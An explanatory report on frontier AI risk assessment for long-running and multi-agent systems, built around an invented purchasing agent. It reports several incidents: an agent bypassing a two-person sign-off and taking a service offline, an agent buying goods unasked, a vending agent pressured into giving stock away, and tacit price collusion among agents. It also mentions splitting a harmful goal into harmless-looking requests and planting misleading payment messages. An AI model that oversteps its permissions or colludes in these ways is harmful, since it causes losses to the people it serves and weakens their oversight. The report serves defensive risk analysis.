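# Assessing frontier AI risks that appear over long runs, among many actors and down the value chain

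## What tests of single answers leave out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text and, with suitable software, can also write and run code, operate websites and spend money. Assessing their risks means working out what harm they could cause, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Developers do much of this work before they release a model, and government institutes, outside testers and the firms that buy the model do some of it too. They mainly use evaluations, which are tests of the model itself.

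Many evaluations test one reply to one question. This made sense when models only answered questions, but it is less suitable for a model that works for days, interacts with other companies' software and reaches the public through firms its developer has no contact with.

### What an evaluation measures

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. A single-turn evaluation has one prompt and one reply. The grader may be a program that compares the reply with a known answer, a second model that applies written criteria, or a human expert. A single-turn safety test might use 100 differently worded requests for dangerous help and report the share of replies that the grader marks as harmful. Because a model's output varies between tries, testers repeat each task. Anthropic calculates that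 an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try will succeed on three tries in a row only about 42% of the time.

An agent is a language model connected to tools by software called a scaffold, so that it can take actions in a series of steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts of a scaffold: code that turns the model's text into actions, code that feeds the results back, access to outside software, and some form of memory. The model reads the situation and chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. The sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run is called the trajectory.

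Grading a trajectory is harder than grading a reply. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the grader has to check whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The score also depends on both the model and the scaffold, so changing the scaffold can change the score and the kind of failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between human checks. In one of their cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, whereas a chatbot that misread the request in the same way would have cost him nothing.

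### Capability, propensity and risk

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but assigns them unfairly because it favours one gender or age group. The paper also explains why the two need different scales. More capability raises the chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an investor with no aversion to risk is reckless, and one with too much never invests. In the paper's tests on six families of models, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

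A model's propensity to take dangerous actions can matter even when it lacks the capability to carry them out. *PropensityBench*, a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, gives models simulated tools that would do the dangerous part for them. Under pressure, such as a shortage of resources, the models frequently chose the high-risk tool, although they could not have carried out the act unaided. A capability test would have rated them safe, but that rating would no longer hold once someone supplied the tool. Developers have begun to report on propensities, though some of the reporting is thin. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers only one, a tendency to contradict what the model has learned.

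Neither capability nor propensity is by itself a risk, as safety engineers usually define the term. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. An agent's authority to spend money is a hazard even if the agent never misspends any. The probability of harm depends on how often people or property are exposed to the hazard, whether a harmful event then occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

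A single-turn score gives information about the harmful event, but only under the conditions of the test. It gives almost none about exposure or whether anyone could have stepped in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of capability tests in general. Developers use the results to decide on safeguards and release dates, but the results do not measure risk, and there is little guidance on how to estimate risk from them.

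A short test can miss a risk in three ways. Small errors or permissions may accumulate over many steps, the agent's behaviour may depend on what other actors do, or the harm may arise only after other firms have adapted and deployed the model.

### Errors and permissions that accumulate

Suppose each step an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through *n* steps without a serious error is then 0.999 to the power *n*. A tester who runs 100 single-step tests will find no serious error about 90% of the time, but the agent has a 63% chance of making at least one in a 1,000-step run.

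Running more single-step tests helps, but ruling out rare errors takes a very large number of them. One hundred tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3% per step. To keep the chance of a serious error in the 1,000-step run to 5% or less, a company would need a rate of no more than about 0.005% per step. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 58,000 tests without a failure.

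The 63% figure assumes that an error at one step leaves the odds at the next unchanged. Real runs break this assumption in both directions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that early mistakes persist and distort later work, while *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training over many turns helps most after something has gone wrong. The figure is best read as an illustration of how length matters, not as a forecast for any actual agent.

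Experiments show that damage can accumulate over many edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents and then reverse each edit, so a perfect model would end with the original document. Every edit was a fresh single-turn session, so damage could carry over only through the document. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level, scoring 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 for similarity to the original. After twenty, they scored 48.3 and 64.1. If each pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first, both would have finished near 40, so the short test gave the wrong ranking and was a poor basis for extrapolation. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better, but the objection to the two-edit test does not depend on the absolute scores.

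Rankings of newer agents also change as conversations get longer. In *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversation with simulated users, GPT-6 Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third turn and first by the eighth. Safety results also change with length, though less dramatically. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same scenarios, with the same attacker, for four turns and for ten. The share of unsafe runs rose modestly, from 43.3% to 49.4%, but for failures that the benchmark classes as long-horizon instability it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Evidence also comes from reports of systems in use, including OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

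Permissions can accumulate without any step going wrong. An agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, each with permission. If it keeps the right to change settings after it no longer needs to, an attacker who takes control of a later step can change them too. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this privilege creep, and a test that only checks whether each action was allowed will miss it. One example, from the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, is Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Its task was to fix a bug, but it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

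### Behaviour that depends on others

Over three weeks, people persuaded an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to give away items and set prices to zero in the vending business it ran, until the business went broke. A tester could have asked this agent once for a free item and recorded a refusal. That result would not show how the agent responds to the fortieth request, from someone who has adjusted after seeing earlier attempts fail. Wang and colleagues classify the case as drift over repeated interaction. This is fair, since the ways risks escape such tests often overlap, but the failure also depended on customers pressing the agent.

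A system's safety depends partly on how others act, including whether they deliberately pressure it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) notes that an attacker can divide a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. A grader who judges each turn separately will see nothing wrong. Failures can also occur when nobody is hostile. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent accepts the forecast and places rush orders for materials at premium prices. It has done its own job correctly, and a test that supplied a correct forecast would give it full marks. Such a test would miss both causes of the failure, which are the wrong forecast and the lack of any check between the two agents.

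This is why evidence about each agent separately is not enough to assess the group. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most current assessments still examine models in isolation. There are practical reasons for this, since a test with several live participants costs more, takes longer and is harder to repeat exactly.

### Harm that begins downstream

Few people use a model exactly as its developer trained it. Another firm adds a scaffold, instructions and data, then sells the product to a company that offers it to customers. These organisations and the people affected at the end make up the value chain. The EU's AI Act has legal names for most of them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market, a downstream provider as whoever builds a model into their own system, and a deployer as whoever uses a system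 under their authority. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, expressly covers harm that can spread at scale along this chain.

For example, Lovable offers an agent that writes web applications for its customers. The agent wrote access control code that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the flaw went out in more than 170 applications. It exposed the users of those applications to harm, and they may never have heard of Lovable or the firm that trained the underlying model.

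That firm could have tested whether its model writes sound access control, and it should. But it could not have tested the applications, because they did not yet exist, or known what data their owners would store behind the faulty check, which determined how severe the harm was. Longer tests by the developer address accumulation, and tests with more participants address dependence on others, but part of the downstream risk arises only after the developer has finished testing.

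### A purchasing agent

An invented case will make the later methods easier to compare. A mid-sized manufacturer runs an AI purchasing agent that buys packaging, spare parts and workshop supplies. It may order only from suppliers on an approved list, and it may spend up to €5,000 per order and €60,000 per month without asking. A human buyer must approve anything larger.

The purchasing agent deals with about forty suppliers. Some respond through sales staff, and a dozen use AI sales agents built by other firms. Those agents are designed to get higher prices, while the purchasing agent is designed to get lower ones. Between sessions, it keeps a file of past prices, late deliveries, promises and notes on whom to trust. A procurement manager reads a weekly summary, sees individual orders only on request, and can switch the agent off. The manufacturer bought the agent from a software company,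 which had put its own scaffold around a frontier developer's model.

At fifty steps a working day, the agent passes 1,000 steps in four weeks, and the manufacturer means to run it for years.

Assessors start by listing the ways such an agent could cause harm and ranking them by the probability and size of the harm. Next they test one agent over hours or days, then several agents together, and people who use AI systems for months. After that they have to judge how far the results hold in real use, trace effects from the model's developer down to the people affected, and learn from what goes wrong after release.

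## Listing the ways harm could arise

Assessors must first decide what system they are assessing. They then list the ways harm could arise, because they cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of. Standards bodies call this step risk identification, which means finding and describing the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the existing controls (measures that reduce the risk).

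It is not obvious where to draw the system's boundary for the purchasing agent. The narrowest boundary would contain only the model and its scaffold, leaving out the agent's file of notes, the human buyer and the procurement manager. Most of what could go wrong involves at least one of these. A wider boundary takes in the suppliers' sales agents, which the manufacturer cannot inspect but deals with every day. The assessors choose the wider boundary and write down what they do not know about the suppliers' side. They will find little guidance on this choice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list the parts that an AI product takes from other firms, which leaves blind spots where those parts meet.

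Assessors also have to say what people will use the system for, including uses that nobody intended. Most organisations do not list misuse systematically. Here, an employee might use the agent to steer orders to a relative's firm, or a supplier might hide instructions to the agent in a quotation.

The next step is to list the people affected. A manufacturer will think of itself first, but some standards call for a much wider search. One from the engineering body IEEE, described by Ziosi and colleagues, uses self-driving cars as its example and lists parking enforcers, taxi unions and disability advocates as well as drivers. For the purchasing agent, the list should include the workshop staff who handle the parts and the small supplier that loses its orders, without ever learning why, because of a false note in the agent's file.

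Once assessors have set the boundary and identified the people involved, they can trace how harm might come about. If the hazard is the agent's authority to spend, an order for the wrong part is an event and an idle machine is a consequence. Some sources of risk are not dangerous in themselves. For example, prices go unchecked if the buyer and the manager each assume that the other is checking them.

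Each item goes into a risk register, which should also record the scope, the assumptions, the method that produced the item, and dated versions. Recording the assumptions makes it possible to tell when an entry is out of date. For example, if an entry assumes that the agent asks a human whenever a quotation lacks a unit, someone has to check that assumption again when the software company replaces the underlying model. The register should also record how much testing the existing controls have had, since many controls for frontier AI are too new to have a track record.

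### Lists, questions and diagrams

The quickest way to start is with an existing list. The AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers have described, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems. Such taxonomies reduce blind spots and give people from different departments a shared vocabulary. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that taxonomies can also look more complete than they are. The manufacturer will find fraud in a general taxonomy, but not the €5,000 limit. Databases of past incidents also help, although they over-represent failures that attracted publicity.

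In the structured what-if technique, a group turns prompts such as timing and amount into questions. It might ask, for example, "What if a sales agent sends the same quotation twice?" or "What if its prices are in dollars?" The technique takes little effort and suits an early meeting, but its results depend heavily on who attends. A group without anyone from the workshop may never ask what happens when a part fits but is too weak.

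Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is more methodical. Analysts break the system into elements and ask how each one could fail, why, and with what effect. They would find that the agent's file could become corrupted or that the ordering software could drop a message, but they would be less likely to find harm that arises while every element is working.

A fishbone diagram works in the other direction, from an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Analysts write the event at the head of the fish, such as a production line stopping because a part is missing, and draw the causes as bones. This helps when they know what they fear but not how it could happen. It works poorly for causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between firms.

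Analysts use scenarios to look further ahead. They extend existing trends for the near future and construct credible stories for the distant future. They might ask what the manufacturer would do if all forty suppliers used sales agents and no employee remembered how to negotiate. A scenario can reveal consequences that do not appear in any diagram of the present system. Scenario analysis works less well for a frontier model whose products do not yet exist.

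### Guidewords for the purchasing agent

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for process plants. Analysts divide a process into parts and state what each part should do. They then apply a fixed set of guidewords to each part. Each guideword suggests a way the part could depart from its intended function, and the analysts look for the causes and consequences of that departure.

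For example, "more" can be applied to the number of orders. The agent should place one order for each need, but it buys €12,000 of pump parts as three orders of €4,000, each below the €5,000 limit. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, since its notes might record only that small orders go through faster.

"Late" applies to when the agent places an order. The agent waits for a better price on a spare bearing, and the bearing arrives two days after the machine has stopped. "Other than" applies to what the agent orders. A supplier offers a cheaper hydraulic hose with the same dimensions but a lower pressure rating, the agent accepts it, and the hose bursts beside a mechanic.

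An hour's work with three guidewords has turned up a bypassed control, a stoppage and an injury. But the method looks for departures from what each part should do, so it needs a clear statement of what that is. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set HAZOP aside for AI agents partly for this reason and partly because it does not allow for adversaries. They also set aside FMEA and several related methods, which trace accidents to the failure of individual parts.

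### Harm without a failed component

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on a different account of accidents, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. On this account, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part. A loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes this point about AI in particular.

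Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, which is narrower than the usual meaning.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what can direct each process and what information comes back.
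3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. It could be missing, it could be harmful when given, it could come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it could last too long or stop too soon.
4. They work out scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action.

For the purchasing agent, one loss is that the manufacturer overpays for years. The corresponding hazard is that the agent buys at prices nobody compares with the market. In the control structure, the manager sets the agent's limits and receives a weekly summary, and the agent accepts or rejects quotations. The sales agents are also controllers, because they set the quotations and can see which ones succeed.

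The action "accept a quotation" could lead to harm in four ways. The agent might reject a fair offer and leave the workshop short of supplies, accept an offer after it has lapsed, keep a standing order running after the need has passed, or accept a price that is too high. For the last of these, the analysts ask what information would lead the agent to accept.

The agent compares each quotation with its file of past prices. Suppose it accepts anything within 2% of the last price it paid. The sales agents find by trial that a 2% rise goes through, and each price the agent pays becomes the reference for the next. One rise a month increases prices by 27% in a year. If spending began at €40,000 a month, it would not pass the €60,000 limit until the twenty-first rise. The weekly summary compares each week only with the one before, so the manager notices nothing. Rival quotations might restrain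 a single supplier, but not if the rivals' agents were raising prices at the same pace.

Nothing has failed in this example, since the purchasing agent followed its rule, the sales agents did what their makers wanted, and the right goods arrived on time. The HAZOP above misses the hazard because each price is within the range the designers intended. A sharp HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "more" to the reference price, but only if someone already suspected that it could drift. In STPA, analysts find the hazard because they routinely ask where a controller gets its information.

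The entry in the register might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent's own past payments determine what it will accept |
| Events | Sales agents raise quotations by 2% at a time; the purchasing agent accepts and updates its file |
| Consequence | Overpayment of about 27% after a year |
| People affected | The manufacturer's owners and staff; its customers, if it passes on the cost |
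| Existing controls | Monthly limit (no effect before the twenty-first rise); weekly summary (contains no market price) |
| Assumptions | Spending starts at €40,000 a month; prices rise monthly; rival suppliers do not undercut |
| Method and version | STPA; version 1, for the current model and scaffold |

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside a developer, and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit, including conflicting business priorities and staff without enough authority to act. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius grants that other systematic methods might have found much the same. The result is evidence for using some structured method, but it does not show that STPA is better than the alternatives.

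Cost is a common objection. Mylius answers it with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI, and the estimate was made in hindsight.

Another objection is that STPA depends on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied it to AI coding agents inside a developer, accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They reply that the method leaves a record of each judgement for others to dispute. In one of their scenarios, a shutdown command arrives too late because approval is slow, a problem that a checklist would miss if it recorded only whether the command exists.

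Carlucci and colleagues paired STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts ask whether ordinary variation can add up to harm even when the controls work as designed. For example, over some months staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never gone off and review a growing volume of work with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken oversight. The purchasing agent's manager could weaken it in the same way by raising limits after every quiet quarter. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but they had only public documents, so they could not confirm that any of these patterns occurs.

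They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and warn that this can skew what analysts consider. Mylius expects this help to make thorough analysis cheaper, since a structured method divides the work into small tasks that people can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to the AI-assisted tool itself and finds hazards such as model calls that nobody logs and reports that go out with unresolved errors.

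### Searching by aspects of the system

STPA begins with losses that the analysts can already name. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to search more widely. It divides the characteristics of an AI system and its setting into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings through which the system can act, such as the purchasing agent's access to a bank account. Impact domains are what could be harmed, from individuals to the biosphere. The taxonomy has four more levels below these categories, narrowing to individual hazards.

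Assessors go through the aspects in three ways. One is bottleneck analysis, in which they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level and hold everything else fixed. For example, if the purchasing agent became as persuasive as it plausibly could, with the same budget and tools, it might talk a supplier's junior employee into a contract the supplier cannot afford to honour.

They also separate harm through incompetence, such as misreading a unit, from harm through competence. For example, an agent might bargain so well that it bankrupts the only maker of a vital part, a result its owner did not want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and consider it harder to assess, because ordinary accuracy tests measure failure at the task. The two can combine, as when an agent negotiates skilfully but misunderstands what it is authorised to promise.

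Finally, assessors consider aspects in pairs. Knowledge of a supplier's cash problems and the ability to delay payment are each unremarkable, but together they allow coercion. There are too many larger combinations to check one by one, so for these the framework relies on known and imagined threats.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains why this might be an advance. Classical probabilistic risk assessment, used in the nuclear and aerospace industries, assumes that analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system could fail. When they cannot, going through the aspects in order gives them somewhere to look, though it does not guarantee that they will find everything. The taxonomy's hazards are examples, and assessors have to add others for their own system. Wisakanto and colleagues openly trade depth for breadth. The manufacturer could sensibly search by aspect first and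 then apply STPA to the few hazards that look worst.

### Several agents, one operator or many

General methods leave assessors to work out for themselves how agents might upset one another. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has produced two reports that offer more specific prompts. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls every agent. They describe six ways in which such a group can fail:

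- One agent's error passes to the next, like the misread forecast that led to the rush orders.
- Agents misread or leave out information in their messages.
- Agents built on similar models share the same blind spots.
- Agents agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or intends.
- Agents pursue goals that are sensible individually but clash.

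A table in the report matches these failures to four typical arrangements of agents, so an assessor can find the nearest arrangement and see which failures deserve attention. A single agent is exposed to only one, its own errors carrying forward. A "task force", in which each agent has its own lasting job, is exposed to all six. The manufacturer would have a task force if it added one agent to keep the shelves full and another to conserve cash, leaving the purchasing agent with conflicting demands. Reid and colleagues leave the organisation concerned to judge how severe each failure would be, since that depends on what the agents are doing.

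The purchasing agent already deals with agents that the manufacturer does not control, so the 2025 report covers only part of its situation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, extends the analysis across organisations. It distinguishes three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations operate under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Standing supply contracts would put the purchasing agent in the middle tier.

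A system can change tier without its owner doing anything. The report warns that an agent built to deal with people may end up dealing with another agent once the supplier or customer starts using one. About twenty-eight of the manufacturer's suppliers still reply through sales staff. Any of them could switch to an agent at any time, so the register should state which suppliers use agents and when somebody last checked.

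Dealing across organisations brings new sources of risk. Neither side can inspect the other's agent or logs, or undo a commitment alone. They may also use the same words differently. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The delivery is missed even though neither agent has malfunctioned. A HAZOP team would probably find this under "late", but might well look for the cause in the supplier's warehouse.

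The report also covers tacit collusion, in which agents settle on high prices just by observing one another. This could keep the rival suppliers' prices rising together in the price example. The report's field evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers. The evidence for language-model agents comes from simulations. There is even less direct experience of agents bargaining with each other. Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the report describes the suppliers' side as human. Much of the list for the middle tier is therefore informed prediction, and the report does not present it as complete.

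A deeper difficulty with such lists is that conventional risk management requires assessors to list what an activity involves before they approve it, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Reid and colleagues found that many such agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve them. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until a list becomes possible, as the manufacturer did with its approved suppliers and spending limits. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors might instead approve an agent's plans, or let evidence build up as they would with an apprentice. The comparison with an apprentice is limited, because an agent cannot be held to account.

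### What frontier developers must identify, and what they publish

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes risk identification a formal commitment for developers of the most capable models. Developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other means, and the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

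The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to use a structured process to identify the systemic risks of their models, and then to develop scenarios for each risk. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this happens before every major deployment decision, such as a release or a significant update. Signatories report the results to the EU's AI Office and, according to the law firm BCLP, must submit the report before placing the model on the market.

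The chapter applies to model providers, not to the systems that other firms build with their models. It does not require the manufacturer or its software supplier to list anything, though other rules may.

The Code directs developers to look beyond the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that its sources of risk include affordances, configuration and context as well as capabilities and propensities. They argue that many companies' own safety frameworks are narrower, focusing on capabilities, such as help with weapons or AI research, and propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. These frameworks are less systematic about the tools, access and surroundings that a model will have in use. Mylius adds that the frameworks available in 2025 mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards.

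One argument for the companies' approach is that the frameworks address a small number of catastrophic harms, and Mylius accepts that developers who already know which hazards worry them most should concentrate on preventing those. Even so, giving a model a bank account changes the hazard it poses.

More recent documents support the criticism only in part. Carlucci and colleagues examined version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, together with the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports and legislation. They found that the documents cover one deployment context, the developer's own use of its models, in some detail, describing access controls, restricted environments, monitoring and code review. The documents are much weaker on who is responsible. They name no one to keep the rules behind these controls up to date, and they give no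 role the authority to narrow a deployment, although one role has the authority to widen it.

So developers do consider deployment context, but they describe safeguards for it more fully than they describe who must notice when those safeguards no longer fit. Because Carlucci and colleagues pooled the documents, their findings cannot be attributed to Anthropic's policy or any other single framework. They also looked only inside the developer, where the company can see how people use its model. Another organisation holds the €5,000 limit and the file of past prices.

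## Ranking risks and estimating their size

A risk register for the purchasing agent could have a hundred entries, and the assessors may have time to study only ten of them closely. To choose which ones, they need a rough idea of how large each risk is and which estimates are too unreliable to act on.

### The risk matrix

The usual first step is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell and start with the risks closest to the "likely and severe" corner. A group can fill in a matrix in an afternoon without any data. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice accepts a matrix as one way to express a risk estimate, alongside scores and probability distributions.

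Reading the cells as a ranking is misleading because one cell can hold risks of very different sizes. Suppose the manufacturer uses three bands for likelihood (below 10% a year, 10–50%, above 50%) and three for severity (below €10,000, €10,000–€100,000, above €100,000). An 11% chance of losing €11,000 and a 49% chance of losing €99,000 both land in the middle cell. Their expected losses (probability multiplied by cost) are €1,210 and €48,510, a fortyfold difference.

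A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. A 55% chance of losing €10,500 goes into a higher cell than a 45% chance of losing €90,000, although the first risk has an expected loss of about €5,800 and the second €40,500.

Some organisations number the likelihood and severity bands and multiply the two numbers, which creates another kind of tie. Late packaging (likelihood 3, severity 1) then gets the same score as a hydraulic hose that bursts beside a mechanic (likelihood 1, severity 3). The numbers only rank the bands, so their product has no clear meaning.

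Finer and better-defined bands help. Wisakanto and colleagues use ten risk levels and give each likelihood band stated odds, so that "unlikely" means the same thing to every assessor. But any set of bands produces ties, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. A matrix is good enough to separate the burst hose from a misspelt invoice, but it is a poor guide to the order of risks in neighbouring cells, so assessors need a model to rank those.

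### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A risk model is an explicit chain of events from hazard to harm, with a probability for each link and a size for the harm. Engineers have several ways to draw the chain, and nuclear engineers use two of them together, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a triggering event and branches forward through what might happen next.

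In one entry from the register, someone sends a message with false bank details for a supplier, and the agent pays the wrong account. The €5,000 limit doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes the payee on a large order that a human buyer has already approved. One manufacturer's agent makes only about 500 purchasing runs a year, too few to show much about rare events, so the software company that sold it estimates the risk across all 200 of its customers.

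The top event in the fault tree is money reaching the wrong account without anyone stopping it. For this to happen, a misleading message must arrive, the agent must act on it, and the later checks must fail. Analysts join these three events with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. The message can arrive by email or through a supplier's sales agent, so an OR gate joins those two routes. If the routes are independent, the probability that a message arrives by at least one of them is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If email affects 0.6% of runs and sales agents affect 0.4%, that probability is just under 1%.

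The event tree runs the other way. Of 100,000 runs a year, 1% meet a misleading message, which makes 1,000. The agent makes a wrong payment in 2% of those, or 20. Nobody catches 10% of the wrong payments, which leaves 2, and each costs €50,000:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10 × €50,000 = €100,000 a year

A bow-tie diagram combines the two trees. The wrong payment is in the middle, with its causes and the controls that should prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls that limit the damage on the right. Drawing the diagram can show that a control is in the wrong place. Here, the human buyer gives approval before the message arrives, so the approval doesn't prevent the wrong payment.

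Each probability in a chain should be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose the 10% comes from two checks: an accounts clerk misses 25% of wrong payments and the bank misses 40%. Multiplying them is correct only if the bank also misses 40% of the payments the clerk missed. If the same forged letter fools both, the bank might miss 80% of those. The share that nobody catches then doubles to 20%, and the yearly loss doubles with it.

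Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, favour small steps because people can estimate them more easily and match them to particular tests. They concede that splitting can miss routes that no diagram lists but that a specialist would consider when judging a whole break-in at once. Specialists judging separate steps may also each imagine a different attack, so their combined numbers may not describe any attack.

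### Using uncertainty to choose the next test

The €100,000 is the product of five guesses. The software company should give each guess a range that it is 90% sure contains the true value. In the last column below, one input varies at a time while the others stay at their best guess.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Resulting yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 100,000 | 80,000–125,000 | €80,000–€125,000 |
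| Runs that meet a misleading message | 1% | 0.5–2% | €50,000–€200,000 |
| Wrong payment after such a message | 2% | 0.2–20% | €10,000–€1,000,000 |
| Wrong payments that nobody catches | 10% | 5–20% | €50,000–€200,000 |
| Cost of each | €50,000 | €25,000–€100,000 | €50,000–€200,000 |

Multiplying all the low values gives €1,000 a year, and multiplying all the high values gives €10 million, but the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs vary independently, and each is as likely to be half its best guess as double it, 90% of the results fall between about €7,000 and €1.4 million.

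The average of those results is roughly €340,000, more than three times the figure from the best guesses. If the true loss is ten times the best guess, the company loses an extra €900,000, but if it is a tenth, the company saves only €90,000. So a company that only multiplies its best guesses will tend to underestimate its average loss.

The third row dominates, so the next test should measure how often the agent pays the wrong account when it meets a misleading message. The company could plant 1,000 such messages in test runs. If the agent made 20 wrong payments, the true rate would probably be between 1.3% and 2.9%. The range for the yearly loss would shrink to about €28,000 to €360,000, and the average would fall to about €135,000. Further tests of the agent would then add little, because the remaining uncertainty is about how often such messages arrive, how often staff catch the payments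 and what each one costs. The company would have to look in its customers' records for that information.

A test is worth running only if some result would change a decision. If the company could forbid the agent from changing bank details with almost no inconvenience, it should do that and test something else.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Many frontier risks can't be measured with an experiment like the one the software company can run. A developer may know how a model scores on hacking puzzles without knowing how much the model would help a criminal. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to link the two through expert elicitation, the structured collection of estimates from specialists.

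*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in a cyberattack, in which a criminal group whose phishing emails have worked tries to build and deploy malware inside a large company. Professional forecasters had already put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Experts were then shown five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

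The method was the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates, and then revises their own. The organisers combine the final estimates without pressing for agreement. In the pilot, the whole process took 15 minutes per puzzle.

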